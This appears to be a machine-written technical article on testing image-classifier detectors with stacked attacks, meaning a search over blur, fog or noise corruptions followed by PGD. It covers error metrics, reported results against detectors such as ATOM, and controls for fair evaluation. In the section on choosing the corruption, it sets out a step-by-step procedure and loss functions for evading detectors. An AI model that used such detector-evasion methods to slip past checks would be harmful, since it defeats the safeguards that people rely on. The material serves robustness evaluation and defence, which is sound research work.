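# Attacks that combine image corruption with gradient perturbation to test detectors

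## Detectors, corruptions and gradient attacks

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A detector checks whether that answer should be relied on by computing a score for the picture and flagging the picture if the score passes a threshold. Researchers test detectors by altering pictures to make the classifier and detector fail. One family of attacks first degrades the picture in a natural-looking way, with blur, fog or lost contrast, and then adds a small perturbation found by following gradients.

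Suppose a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as airplanes, trucks and dogs, is given a photograph of a dog. If the classifier labels it "dog" and the detector doesn't flag it, both are correct. If the detector flags the correctly labelled photograph, that is a false alarm, and someone has to look at a good picture unnecessarily. Now suppose an attacker has altered the photograph so that the classifier labels it "truck". The detector should flag it to stop the wrong label from going any further. If it doesn't, the error goes through undetected.

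The classifier and detector can fail in much the same way without an attack. A photograph of an apple belongs to none of the ten classes, but the classifier still has to pick one and may do so with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

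### What a detector should flag

Adversarial examples and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs call for different detectors. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually very slightly, to make a classifier err. An OOD input is unlike the data on which the classifier was trained. Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper covers the detection of misclassified and OOD inputs, using the classifier's highest class probability as the score and treating a low score as suspicious. They left adversarial examples to separate work.

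An image can be unlike the training data in two ways, for which *COOkeD* (2025) gives the usual terms: a semantic shift brings in new classes, while a covariate shift changes how the known classes look, through lighting, style or image quality. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a broad benchmark of OOD detectors, counts only new classes as OOD, so if dogs are a known class, a detector that flags a blurry dog has made a mistake. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) had already criticized the field's lack of consensus on covariate shift, and it placed corrupted CIFAR-10 images among those that a detector should accept.

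Others disagree, at least about severe cases. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes covariate shifts as a continuum from benign corruptions to artefacts that leave the classifier's task without a sensible answer, and it counts inputs outside the model's reliable operating conditions as OOD. That seems right for a photo of a dog behind enough fog, but nobody has established how much fog is enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds a practical objection. Using a classifier's output to detect changes in appearance works against its design, because engineers design classifiers so that mild changes in appearance don't affect the output.

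The definitions of the two detector tasks can also overlap. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists adversarial perturbations among the covariate shifts. *TASTE* (2026) tests OOD detection separately on new classes, corrupted images and adversarial examples.

This matters for an attack that begins with blur. If an OOD detector flags a blurred photo of a dog, Zhang and colleagues would count a false alarm, while others would count a correct detection. The target is clearer for an adversarial-example detector. Flagging the blurred photo is a false alarm if the classifier still labels it "dog", but a correct detection once a further perturbation changes the label to "truck".

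### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Zhang and colleagues write the detector's rule as

$$G(x)=\begin{cases}1\ (\text{flag}) & \text{if } S(x)\ge\lambda\\ 0\ (\text{pass}) & \text{if } S(x)<\lambda\end{cases}$$

where $S(x)$ is the score of input $x$ and $\lambda$ is the threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad inputs and raises more false alarms. Suppose a detector can give only three scores, and someone runs it on 100 clean images and on 100 adversarial images, all of which fool the classifier. These counts are invented:

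| Detector's score | Clean images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

With the threshold at 0.9, the detector's true-positive rate, the share of bad inputs that it flags, is 60/100, or 60%. Its false-positive rate, the share of good inputs that it flags, is 1/100, or 1%. Its bypass rate, the share of successful adversarial inputs that it fails to flag, is 40/100, or 40%. With the threshold at 0.5, these rates are 90%, 10% and 10%, respectively.

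The bypass rate is calculated only over successful attacks, meaning those that fool the classifier. If the attacker had started from 125 images and failed to fool the classifier on 25 of them, the rate would exclude those 25. It would still be 40% at the higher threshold, although only 40 of 125 attempts, or 32%, would have both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random bad input gets a higher score than a random good one, with ties counting half. The table's images form 10,000 pairs of one adversarial and one clean image. The adversarial image scores higher in 8,640 of them and ties in 1,230, so the AUROC is (8,640 + 615)/10,000, or about 93%. Random scoring gives 50%. A value below 50% means bad inputs tend to score as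 safer than good ones.

This detector has an AUROC of 93%, but it misses 40% of attacks when the false-positive rate is set to 1%. Accuracy is an even worse measure than AUROC. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, a detector that never flags anything will have high accuracy if bad inputs are rare.

Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positives, so their "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate" is the share of familiar images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues report a figure with nearly the same name but treat familiar images as the positives, so theirs is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable.

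### Corruptions and the average case

For natural degradations the usual reference is the benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs for 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
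- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes in five severities, for a total of 75 corruptions. The programs vary the corruptions where possible, such as by generating a different cloud for each foggy image. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied all 75 to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, to create ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because testing a model on the same kind of fog it was trained on reveals little about how it handles fog in general.

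They define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}(f(c(x))=y)\big].$$

Here $x$ is an image with true label $y$, drawn from the data $\mathcal D$; $f$ is the classifier; and $c$ is a corruption drawn from the set $C$. The inner part is the accuracy under one corruption, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over all of them. For adversarial robustness they give

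$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

where $\delta$ is a perturbation that the attacker adds and $b$ is a small limit on its size. The minimum replaces the average, so only the most damaging perturbation counts. (Read literally, the formula uses one $\delta$ for every image. Gradient attacks normally compute a fresh one for each.)

A classifier's minimum accuracy across corruptions can be far below its average. A classifier with 95% accuracy on 74 of the corruptions and 5% on the last one averages 93.8%, but an attacker who can choose the corruption will choose the last one. Random testing is a poor way to find such failures when they are rare. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, a failure that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance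 of exposing.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's main measure of robustness is an average over 15 corruption types. For each type, they add up a classifier's error rates over five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scores 76.7% against AlexNet's 100%. But when they counted only the errors that corruption added to each network's error rate on uncorrupted images, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Most of the apparent gain in robustness was a gain in ordinary accuracy. These experiments tested classifiers, with no detector and no gradient step.

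### The gradient attack

Worst cases need a search, and the standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. PGD repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x^t}L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

The symbols are as follows:

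- $x$ is the original image and $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the true label $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, which stay fixed.
- $\nabla_{x^t}L$ is the gradient: for every pixel value, the direction and rate at which a small change raises the loss.
- $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the direction, plus or minus, so that every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount.
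- $\alpha$ is that amount, the step size.
- $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}$ projects the result back into the allowed region around $x$.

With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, no pixel value may move by more than 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the projection clips any value that goes past this limit. A pixel value of 100, for example, must stay between 92 and 108. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the allowed region, such as 103 for this pixel, and for CIFAR-10 they take steps of 2. Three steps upward give 105, 107 and 109, and the projection clips 109 to 108.

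Measured accuracy under attack depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist PGD at this budget. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% after a single full-size gradient step, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. Each figure under attack is only an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy, since a better search might find more errors. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and they report that 100,000 random restarts ended at very similar losses. That evidence concerns classifiers and their ordinary loss. An attacker who also has to evade a detector needs a different loss, and choosing it takes most of the effort.

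### What the attacker knows

A pixel budget limits only what the attacker may change. A full threat model also states what the attacker wants and knows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed how much this knowledge matters by attacking ten recently proposed adversarial-example detectors under different assumptions. A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters and tries to fool both the classifier and the detector. They also considered attackers who know the detection method but have to train their own copy of the detector. Unlike PGD, their attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works.

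A detector by Metzen and colleagues read the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier and caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested it against their stronger attack, still with zero knowledge of the detector. The best version they could train caught 81% of the adversarial examples and flagged 28% of clean images. With perfect knowledge of the detector, they evaded it completely. This required a 34% larger average change to the image, but the change was still too small to see. A detector for handwritten digits by Grosse and colleagues caught 98.5% of the zero-knowledge attacks. When Carlini and Wagner aimed at it directly, they succeeded every time, with about 10% more distortion.

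To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function with an extra "adversarial" class, whose value is the highest exactly when the detector flags the input. An ordinary attack on this function that targets any real class must then fool both. This did not always work well. A detector by Feinman and colleagues, which switched off random parts of the network and flagged images whose predictions varied from run to run, still caught 60% of these attacks. That result alone could have made the detector look fairly robust, but when Carlini and Wagner averaged the loss over several fixed random settings, 98% of attacks evaded it. They still rated it the best of the ten detectors because it forced roughly five times more distortion on CIFAR-10, though the changes remained invisible.

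Two of Carlini and Wagner's other cases come close to combining perturbations. Against a detector that measured how typical an image's inner features were, they first fooled the classifier on handwritten digits, then continued the gradient search from the resulting image until the detector accepted it. The second case was a defense by Li and colleagues, who had proposed blurring the image by averaging each 3×3 patch of pixels before classification. The blur undid 80% of the low-confidence adversarial examples from attackers unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner perturbed the image before it was blurred, taking gradients through the blur as if it were one more layer of the network, and needed no extra distortion.

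Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone who proposes a detector report its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate and show that it withstands adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the detector. Carlini and colleagues later wrote more bluntly that a detector's success against a zero-knowledge attacker is a bare minimum and no evidence of security, and that Carlini and Wagner regret not having made this explicit in 2017.

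According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, so the fact that a defence was tested with an adaptive attack doesn't prove that the attack was a good one. Detector papers now routinely include an adaptive attack. For example, the final evaluation in *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks that try to cause misclassification and evade detection at the same time, and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also has a detector-aware test.

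In a stacked attack, this informed attacker also uses corruptions. The attacker first applies a corruption of a chosen type and severity to the image, then runs PGD on the corrupted image. Against a classifier with an adversarial-example detector, the attack succeeds only if the final image gets a wrong label and a detector score below the threshold.

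## How a corruption search followed by a gradient attack works

In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) ran a corruption search followed by PGD against nine OOD detectors. This is easier than attacking an adversarial-example detector because the attacker only has to get the detector to accept the image. The image is unfamiliar to begin with, such as a photographed house number shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, so any class the classifier picks is wrong. There seems to be no published test of the same sequence against an adversarial-example detector.

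For each unfamiliar image, Chen and colleagues made 75 corrupted copies, using the 15 types and five severities of Hendrycks and Dietterich, and kept the copy that the detector scored as least suspicious. This step needs only the detector's output. They then ran 40 steps of PGD from that copy, with a budget of 8/255 and full access to the detector. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured its miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images it accepted. The table gives some of these miss rates in percent, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images.

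| Detector | Familiar data | No attack | Corruption search alone | PGD alone | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10 | 3.66 | 56.25 | 99.94 | 99.99 |
| ACET | CIFAR-10 | 12.28 | 66.93 | 74.45 | 96.88 |
| ATOM | CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 25.26 | 20.55 | 38.89 |
| ATOM | CIFAR-100 | 32.30 | 93.15 | 38.72 | 93.44 |
| ACET | SVHN | 0.49 | 17.03 | 29.33 | 99.85 |
| ATOM | SVHN | 0.07 | 5.47 | 7.02 | 96.33 |

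CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. Outlier Exposure trains a network to have low confidence on a large collection of unrelated images, called outliers. ACET does the same with outliers that PGD has altered to raise the network's confidence. ATOM, which Chen and colleagues proposed, gives the network an extra class for unfamiliar images and trains it on PGD-altered outliers. It favours outliers that the current network doesn't separate well from familiar images. None of ATOM's training images are corrupted.

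When CIFAR-10 was the familiar data, seven of the nine detectors missed more than 95% of unfamiliar images under PGD alone, so adding a corruption could barely raise their miss rates. The most informative case is ATOM on SVHN, because it resisted each attack separately but failed when they were applied in sequence. The difference was extreme on one of the six collections, a set of shrunken photographs of scenes. ATOM missed 0.13% of these images after the corruption search and 0.09% after PGD, so separate tests would have made it look nearly perfect, but it missed 96.08% after both.

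Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but the collapse recurred with a different network architecture, where the miss rate was 95.5%. It disappeared when they replaced outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images with crops from ImageNet, which brought ATOM's miss rate on SVHN under the full sequence to 7.30%. The stacked attack's success on SVHN therefore depended heavily on the choice of outliers. They take the ImageNet experiments as a sign that ATOM's success doesn't depend on a particular collection of outliers, which is fair for most of their other results.

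### Testing the two threats separately

Recent detector papers still test corruptions and gradient attacks separately. One example is the Decision Consistency Framework, which Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, evaluate on several image datasets. The framework makes six slightly altered copies of an image: one rotated by 2 degrees, one brighter, one with more contrast, one with faint noise, one with slight blur and one with JPEG compression. It then computes a consistency score

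$$C=\tfrac12 S+\tfrac12(1-D),$$

where $S$ is the share of copies that keep the original label and $D$ is the average change in the classifier's top confidence. If five of the six copies keep the label and the confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.94)/2, or about 0.89. A low score is suspicious. The alterations here are the detector's own, and an attacker's corruption would come before them.

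For the corruption test, Kalita and Singh measured how well the score separates right from wrong predictions on corrupted images, using 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers and all 19 corruption types in the released CIFAR-10-C files. Its AUROC was 0.828, slightly below the 0.835 of the classifier's highest class probability. For the attack test, they started again from clean images, ran 10 steps of PGD, and measured how well the score separates attacked images from clean ones. At budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, its AUROC was 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73. The AUROC of the highest class probability was only 0.37, 0.11 and 0.02, because PGD makes the classifier very confident in the wrong class.

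These AUROCs measure different things, and they cannot be used to calculate the AUROC for images that are blurred and then attacked. The SVHN results show how far that AUROC can be from what separate tests suggest.

### Which images the attacker can reach

Let $\mathcal C$ be the list of corruptions, including "none", which leaves the image $x$ as it is. Let $B_\varepsilon(x)$ be the epsilon ball, the set of images in which no pixel value differs from $x$ by more than $\varepsilon$. An attacker who may use either a corruption or a small perturbation can reach the union

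$$U(x)=\{c(x):c\in\mathcal C\}\cup B_\varepsilon(x).$$

An attacker who may use one after the other can reach the composition

$$K(x)=\{c(x)+\delta:\ c\in\mathcal C,\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}.$$

With 75 corruptions and "none", $K(x)$ consists of 76 epsilon balls, one around each corrupted copy and one around the original. It contains everything in $U(x)$, because choosing "none" gives the whole ball around $x$ and choosing $\delta=0$ gives every corrupted copy. A system is robust on an image if nothing in the set makes it fail, so its true robustness can't be higher under the composition than under the union.

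This argument holds only if the list includes "none". Without it, the composition still contains every corrupted copy but may leave out the ball around the original, because an image within 8/255 of a sharp photograph usually differs from a foggy one by much more than that. Chen and colleagues' 75 candidates didn't include "none". For two of the six collections in their CIFAR-10 experiment, ATOM did slightly better against the sequence than against PGD alone. Its miss rates were 50.33% for the sequence and 52.76% for PGD in one collection, and 51.94% and 52.48% in the other. An incomplete search could also have caused this, since the argument is about true robustness and the figures reflect only what the attacks found. A tester can avoid the problem by also running plain PGD and keeping the more successful result for each image, which makes the combined attack at least as strong as plain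 PGD.

A stacked attack centres the PGD ball on the corrupted image. Suppose fog raises a pixel value from 100 to 160. With a budget of 8/255, PGD can then move the value anywhere from 152 to 168, so it can end up 68 levels from the original although the stated budget is 8. If the program projected onto a ball around the original image instead, it would clip the value to 108 and remove most of the fog. A stacked attack therefore has a different threat model from a plain PGD attack with the same epsilon, and a paper that gives only epsilon hasn't fully described the stacked attack.

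Because the attacker adds $\delta$ after the corruption, PGD never needs a gradient through the blur or fog program. Reversing the order, to $c(x+\delta)$, gives a different set of images and usually requires such gradients, or an approximation where a step such as JPEG compression has no useful ones. (Some attacks on classifiers even learn the order of their steps.)

### Choosing the corruption

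A basic version of the attack on one image goes as follows:

1. Make the 75 corrupted copies, add the original as a 76th candidate, and save the pixels, since the random programs would give a different result on a second run.
2. Compute the attack loss for each candidate.
3. Pick the candidate with the lowest loss.
4. Run PGD from that candidate, keeping every pixel value within epsilon of it.
5. Give the result to the classifier and the detector, and record the label and the score.

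Against an OOD detector, the suspicion score $S(z)$ of a candidate $z$ can serve as the loss. Against an adversarial-example detector the attacker has two conditions to meet, and one loss that covers both is

$$J(z)=\max\{m(z),\ w\,(S(z)-\lambda)\}.$$

Here $m(z)$ is the classifier's output for the true class minus its highest output for any other class, $\lambda$ is the detector's threshold, and $w$ is a positive weight that puts the two parts on a similar scale. The loss is negative exactly when the label is wrong and the score is below the threshold.

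Many attacks use a weighted sum instead, and the weight can greatly change the result. Kalita and Singh attacked their own framework with a loss that rewards both a wrong label and a stable prediction across the six altered copies. At a budget of 4/255 with no weight on stability, 98% of attacks changed the label, and the detector's AUROC was 0.81. With a weight of 1, the figures were 70% and 0.67. With a weight of 5, only 6% of attacks changed the label, and the AUROC fell to 0.09. Most of the attacked images were harmless and very stable, so the low AUROC does not mean that the attack completely evaded the detector.

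*A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on an adversarial-example detector, defines joint success separately from the bypass rate, so the two are not confused. Joint success is the share of images the classifier initially gets right on which the attack both causes an error and evades the detector. Stacked tests should use this measure and count only images whose meaning survives the corruption.

A greedy search picks one candidate and attacks only that one. With 76 candidates and 40 PGD steps, it takes 76 forward passes (single runs of the network) and 40 gradient steps. An exhaustive search runs PGD from every candidate, which takes 76 × 40 = 3,040 gradient steps. Each gradient step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. By that estimate, the greedy search is equivalent to 196 forward passes and the exhaustive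 search to 9,120, about 47 times as many. Chen and colleagues used the greedy search on nearly 55,000 unfamiliar images for each CIFAR detector, and they said they stopped PGD at 40 steps to limit computation.

The greedy search can pick the wrong candidate because it looks at the score before PGD, while the attacker needs a low score afterwards. For a small perturbation, the score changes approximately by the sum of each pixel value's gradient times its change. The best perturbation moves every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ against its gradient, which gives

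$$S(z+\delta)\approx S(z)-\varepsilon\|\nabla S(z)\|_1,$$

where the L1 norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the gradient. Take two corruptions with invented numbers and a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031:

| | Corruption A | Corruption B |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold before PGD | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 5 | 20 |
| Expected reduction from PGD | 0.16 | 0.63 |
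| Expected result | 0.14 above | 0.23 below |

The greedy search picks A, which has the lower score, and the detector still flags the image. From B, PGD would have evaded it.

An attacker can avoid this mistake by ranking the candidates by their expected result instead of their current score, which takes 76 gradient computations instead of 76 forward passes. The approximation gets worse the more the score's surface curves, so a safer compromise is to run a few PGD steps from every candidate and continue only from the best ones. Running five steps from all 76 and another 35 from the best five takes 555 gradient steps, less than a fifth of the exhaustive total. As with plain PGD, even the exhaustive search gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could do, and an attacker could also degrade an image in ways outside the 75 corruptions tested. Proofs that cover a whole set of corruptions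 are a separate approach.

### Why the first step can help the second

For one corruption, Gaussian noise, there is a mathematical link between the errors that it causes and the distance that a gradient attack has to cover. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider noisy copies of a single image, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Let $E$ be the set of images that the classifier gets wrong and $\mu$ the share of noisy copies that fall in it. If the classifier is linear, so that a flat boundary separates right from wrong, the distance from the clean image $x_0$ to the nearest error is exactly

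$$d(x_0,E)=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function and $\mu$ is below one half. The distance here is L2, ordinary straight-line distance. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ gives 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy lies $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5, from the original. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original than the noisy copies that revealed it.

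The theorem is weaker for neural networks, because they aren't linear. Whatever the shape of $E$, half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This bounds the distance to an error from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. That is the relevant distance for a stacked attack, because PGD starts from the corrupted copy. To check how tight the bound is, Ford and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, using five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. The median distance to an error came close to the limit.

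Their experiments have no detector, but the theorem holds for any set, so $E$ can be the set of images that both fool the classifier and get past the detector. If 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma=0.1$ do both, half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an image that does both. If 10% do, the distance falls to 0.13. If none do, the theorem gives no bound on the distance.

The distance is in L2, while PGD usually has an L-infinity budget. A change of 0.23 spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values is about 1/255 for each, well within a budget of 8/255. If the whole change fell on one pixel value, it would be about 59/255, which exceeds that budget. The theorem doesn't show which of these cases applies.

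The linear case also shows why the search matters. Noise moves an image towards a flat boundary as often as away from it, so adding noise once gains an attacker nothing on average, and the typical noisy copy in the example is still 0.23 from an error. But about one copy in 44 lands at least two standard deviations closer to the boundary, which leaves 0.03 or less for PGD to cover. An attacker who draws many copies and keeps the best one therefore gains a lot.

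No comparable theorem covers blur, fog or lost contrast. These corruptions plausibly work by moving the image to a region where the network has had less training. ATOM was trained on PGD-altered outliers but no corrupted ones, so it would be expected to be robust near clean outliers but not necessarily near foggy ones. However, the version trained on ImageNet crops remained robust even though its training included no corrupted images either, so this can't be the whole explanation.

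### Why the first step can backfire

A corruption can also make an image easier to detect. If a detector flags anything unlike its training images, fog may raise the suspicion score by more than PGD can lower it. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) started from this expectation and applied 22 types of corruption to unfamiliar images before testing two OOD detectors, with no gradient step. For the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's inner features lie from those of the training data, blurring and geometric changes multiplied the miss rate by about five on two collections of unfamiliar images but reduced it modestly on two others. Blur can make an unfamiliar picture look more or less familiar, depending on the picture, so applying one fixed corruption to every image may weaken the attack. A search that includes "none" has some protection against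 this because it can leave the image uncorrupted.

An attacker facing an adversarial-example detector has a harder choice, since a corruption that pushes the classifier towards an error may also make the attack easier to detect. Of all the corruption types Kalita and Singh tested, noise inflated the classifier's confidence the most. Comparing an image with a slightly blurred copy also worked best on noise, separating right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.878. The gap between the classifier's two highest outputs, another standard measure of confidence, reached 0.753. Kalita and Singh's explanation is that blur removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. An attacker who used noise to get a wrong label would therefore produce the kind of change that such a detector checks for.

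### Controls

The basic control is to run each step alone, on the same images and with the same threshold. In an invented example, a system handles 96 of 100 images correctly without an attack, 88 after the corruption search alone, 74 after PGD alone, and 52 after both in sequence. The drops are 8, 22 and 44, so the combined drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 44 − 30 = 14.

The system fails on 12 images after the corruption search, on 26 after PGD, and on 48 after the two in sequence. If the 4 images it got wrong from the start are among the failures under both separate attacks, then at most 12 + 26 − 4 = 34 different images fail under one attack or the other. The system therefore handled at least 14 images correctly under each separate attack but failed on them when the attacks were combined.

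For ATOM on SVHN, the miss rates give an excess of 96.26 − (5.40 + 6.95), or about 84 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 37.20 − (23.57 + 18.86), or about −5. The sequence was still clearly stronger than either attack alone, with a miss rate of 38.89% compared with 25.26% and 20.55%. But the detector could have missed up to 44% of the unfamiliar images under at least one of the separate attacks, so the averages don't show that the sequence succeeded on any image where both separate attacks had failed.

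A negative excess doesn't show the opposite either, especially for a weak detector. ACET's separate drops on CIFAR-10 add up to 117 points, but a sequence can't cause a drop of more than 100. To settle the question, a study has to keep the results for every image and compare the sequence with an attack ensemble, which runs the two attacks separately and counts an image as broken if either succeeds.

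Comparing the attack with a random corruption followed by PGD shows how much the search helps. If a random corruption works as well, the system is weak around corrupted images in general, and the search's 76 forward passes were unnecessary. *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement* (2024) uses a related design without a search or a detector, running PGD against classifiers on CIFAR-10-C images of each corruption type. The accuracy of its undefended classifier fell to nearly zero for most corruptions. Undefended classifiers usually do about as badly under PGD on clean images, so this result doesn't show what the corruption added.

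A stacked attack also uses more computation than plain PGD, which may explain some of its advantage. Chen and colleagues' stronger version of plain PGD, with 100 steps and five random restarts, helps to rule this out. It used 500 gradient steps per image, far more computation than the original stacked attack's corruption search and 40 steps. On CIFAR-10, it raised ATOM's miss rate from 20.55% under plain PGD to 26.88%, still well below the stacked attack's 38.89%. On SVHN, the miss rate was 8.33% under the stronger PGD and 96.33% under the stacked attack.

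False alarms should be tested separately on harmless corrupted images. Suppose a detector flags 1% of clean photographs and 60% of harmless foggy ones. It would probably stop most attacks that start with fog, but its false alarms would make it useless in real fog. Chen and colleagues measured false alarms only on uncorrupted familiar images. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests an adversarial-example detector on harmless corrupted images, using the CIFAR version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions. It reports 96% detection accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99 for Gaussian noise, and concludes that the detector doesn't mistake natural corruptions for attacks. That is a broad conclusion to draw from noise, because blur and noise behave very differently in Kalita and Singh's experiments. A stacked test should report false alarms for every corruption type and severity that the attacker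 may choose.

Finally, the subject of the image must stay recognizable after corruption. If fog hides a dog completely, "truck" is no worse an answer than "dog". Out-of-distribution tests are less affected, because a blurred house number still doesn't belong to a class such as "truck". The problem is serious for tests of adversarial-example detectors, because the search selects the most damaging corruption, which may well be one that makes the image unrecognizable.

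The size of a change to an image doesn't determine whether the image keeps its meaning. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) call a change safe if the true class stays the same and unsafe if it doesn't. In their example, a photograph of a rose hip still shows a rose hip after noise, motion blur or altered saturation, each of which changes pixel values by a maximum of 240 levels. Another change with the same maximum turns it into a picture of something else.

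They propose a measure that depends on direction. For an image $x$ and a change $\delta$, it is

$$d(x,\delta)=\sup_{u}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g(x,u)}.$$

Here $u$ ranges over the unsafe directions, those in which a large enough move would change the image's true class. The distance one can move in direction $u$ before the class changes is $g(x,u)$, and $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is how far $\delta$ moves the image in that direction. The measure is the largest ratio of $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ to $g(x,u)$ over all unsafe directions. If the true class changes after 10 units in some direction and a blur moves the image 3 units that way, the ratio for that direction is 0.3, however far the blur also moves the image perpendicular to it. In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training images of other classes.

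This measure suits changes that turn one object into another better than changes that leave no object. Its definitions give every possible image a true class, so no image can count as unrecognisable. Dense fog moves a photograph of a dog towards plain grey, which may not be the direction of any other class, so the foggy image could get a low value even after the dog has disappeared.

Asking someone to name what is in an altered image tests whether it still shows its original class. Kalita and Singh gave 360 altered images and 60 clean ones to a vision-language model, which didn't see the original labels, and it named the original class for all 420. Their alterations were very mild, though, and they point out that no human raters confirmed the result. For a stacked attack, the check should use the final images, after PGD, at every severity the search may choose. People should do at least part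 of the checking, because a perturbation made to fool one network may also fool the network that checks it.

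## Composed attacks on image classifiers

Most research on chaining attacks concerns image classifiers with no detector attached. A classifier alone is a simpler target because the attack only has to change the label. Researchers have varied which steps they chain, how many, and in what order. When a chain causes a classifier to mislabel more images than its steps do separately, the steps may reinforce one another, or the chain may have changed the images more.

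### Searching for a sequence

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, build an attack from smaller attacks, each of which starts from the image that the previous one produced:

$$s(x)=A_N(\cdots A_2(A_1(x))\cdots).$$

"Composite Adversarial Attacks" builds sequences from a pool of 32 entries: six attacks with an L-infinity budget, six with an L2 budget, 19 for sequences without an overall budget, and a step that does nothing. A search picks the steps and their order and, for the attacks with a budget, each step's magnitude and number of iterations. With eight values for each of those two settings, there are (7 × 8 × 8)³, or about 90 million, L-infinity sequences of length three. A genetic algorithm searches a tiny part of this space, starting with 20 random sequences and making ten new ones in each of 40 generations by recombining and altering the better ones.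 It favours sequences that cause more errors with fewer gradient computations. Against one CIFAR-10 classifier, it found a sequence that reduced accuracy to 49.18%, compared with 52.09% for the best of 100 random sequences.

This search settles on one sequence for a whole dataset, whereas Chen and colleagues chose a separate corruption for every image.

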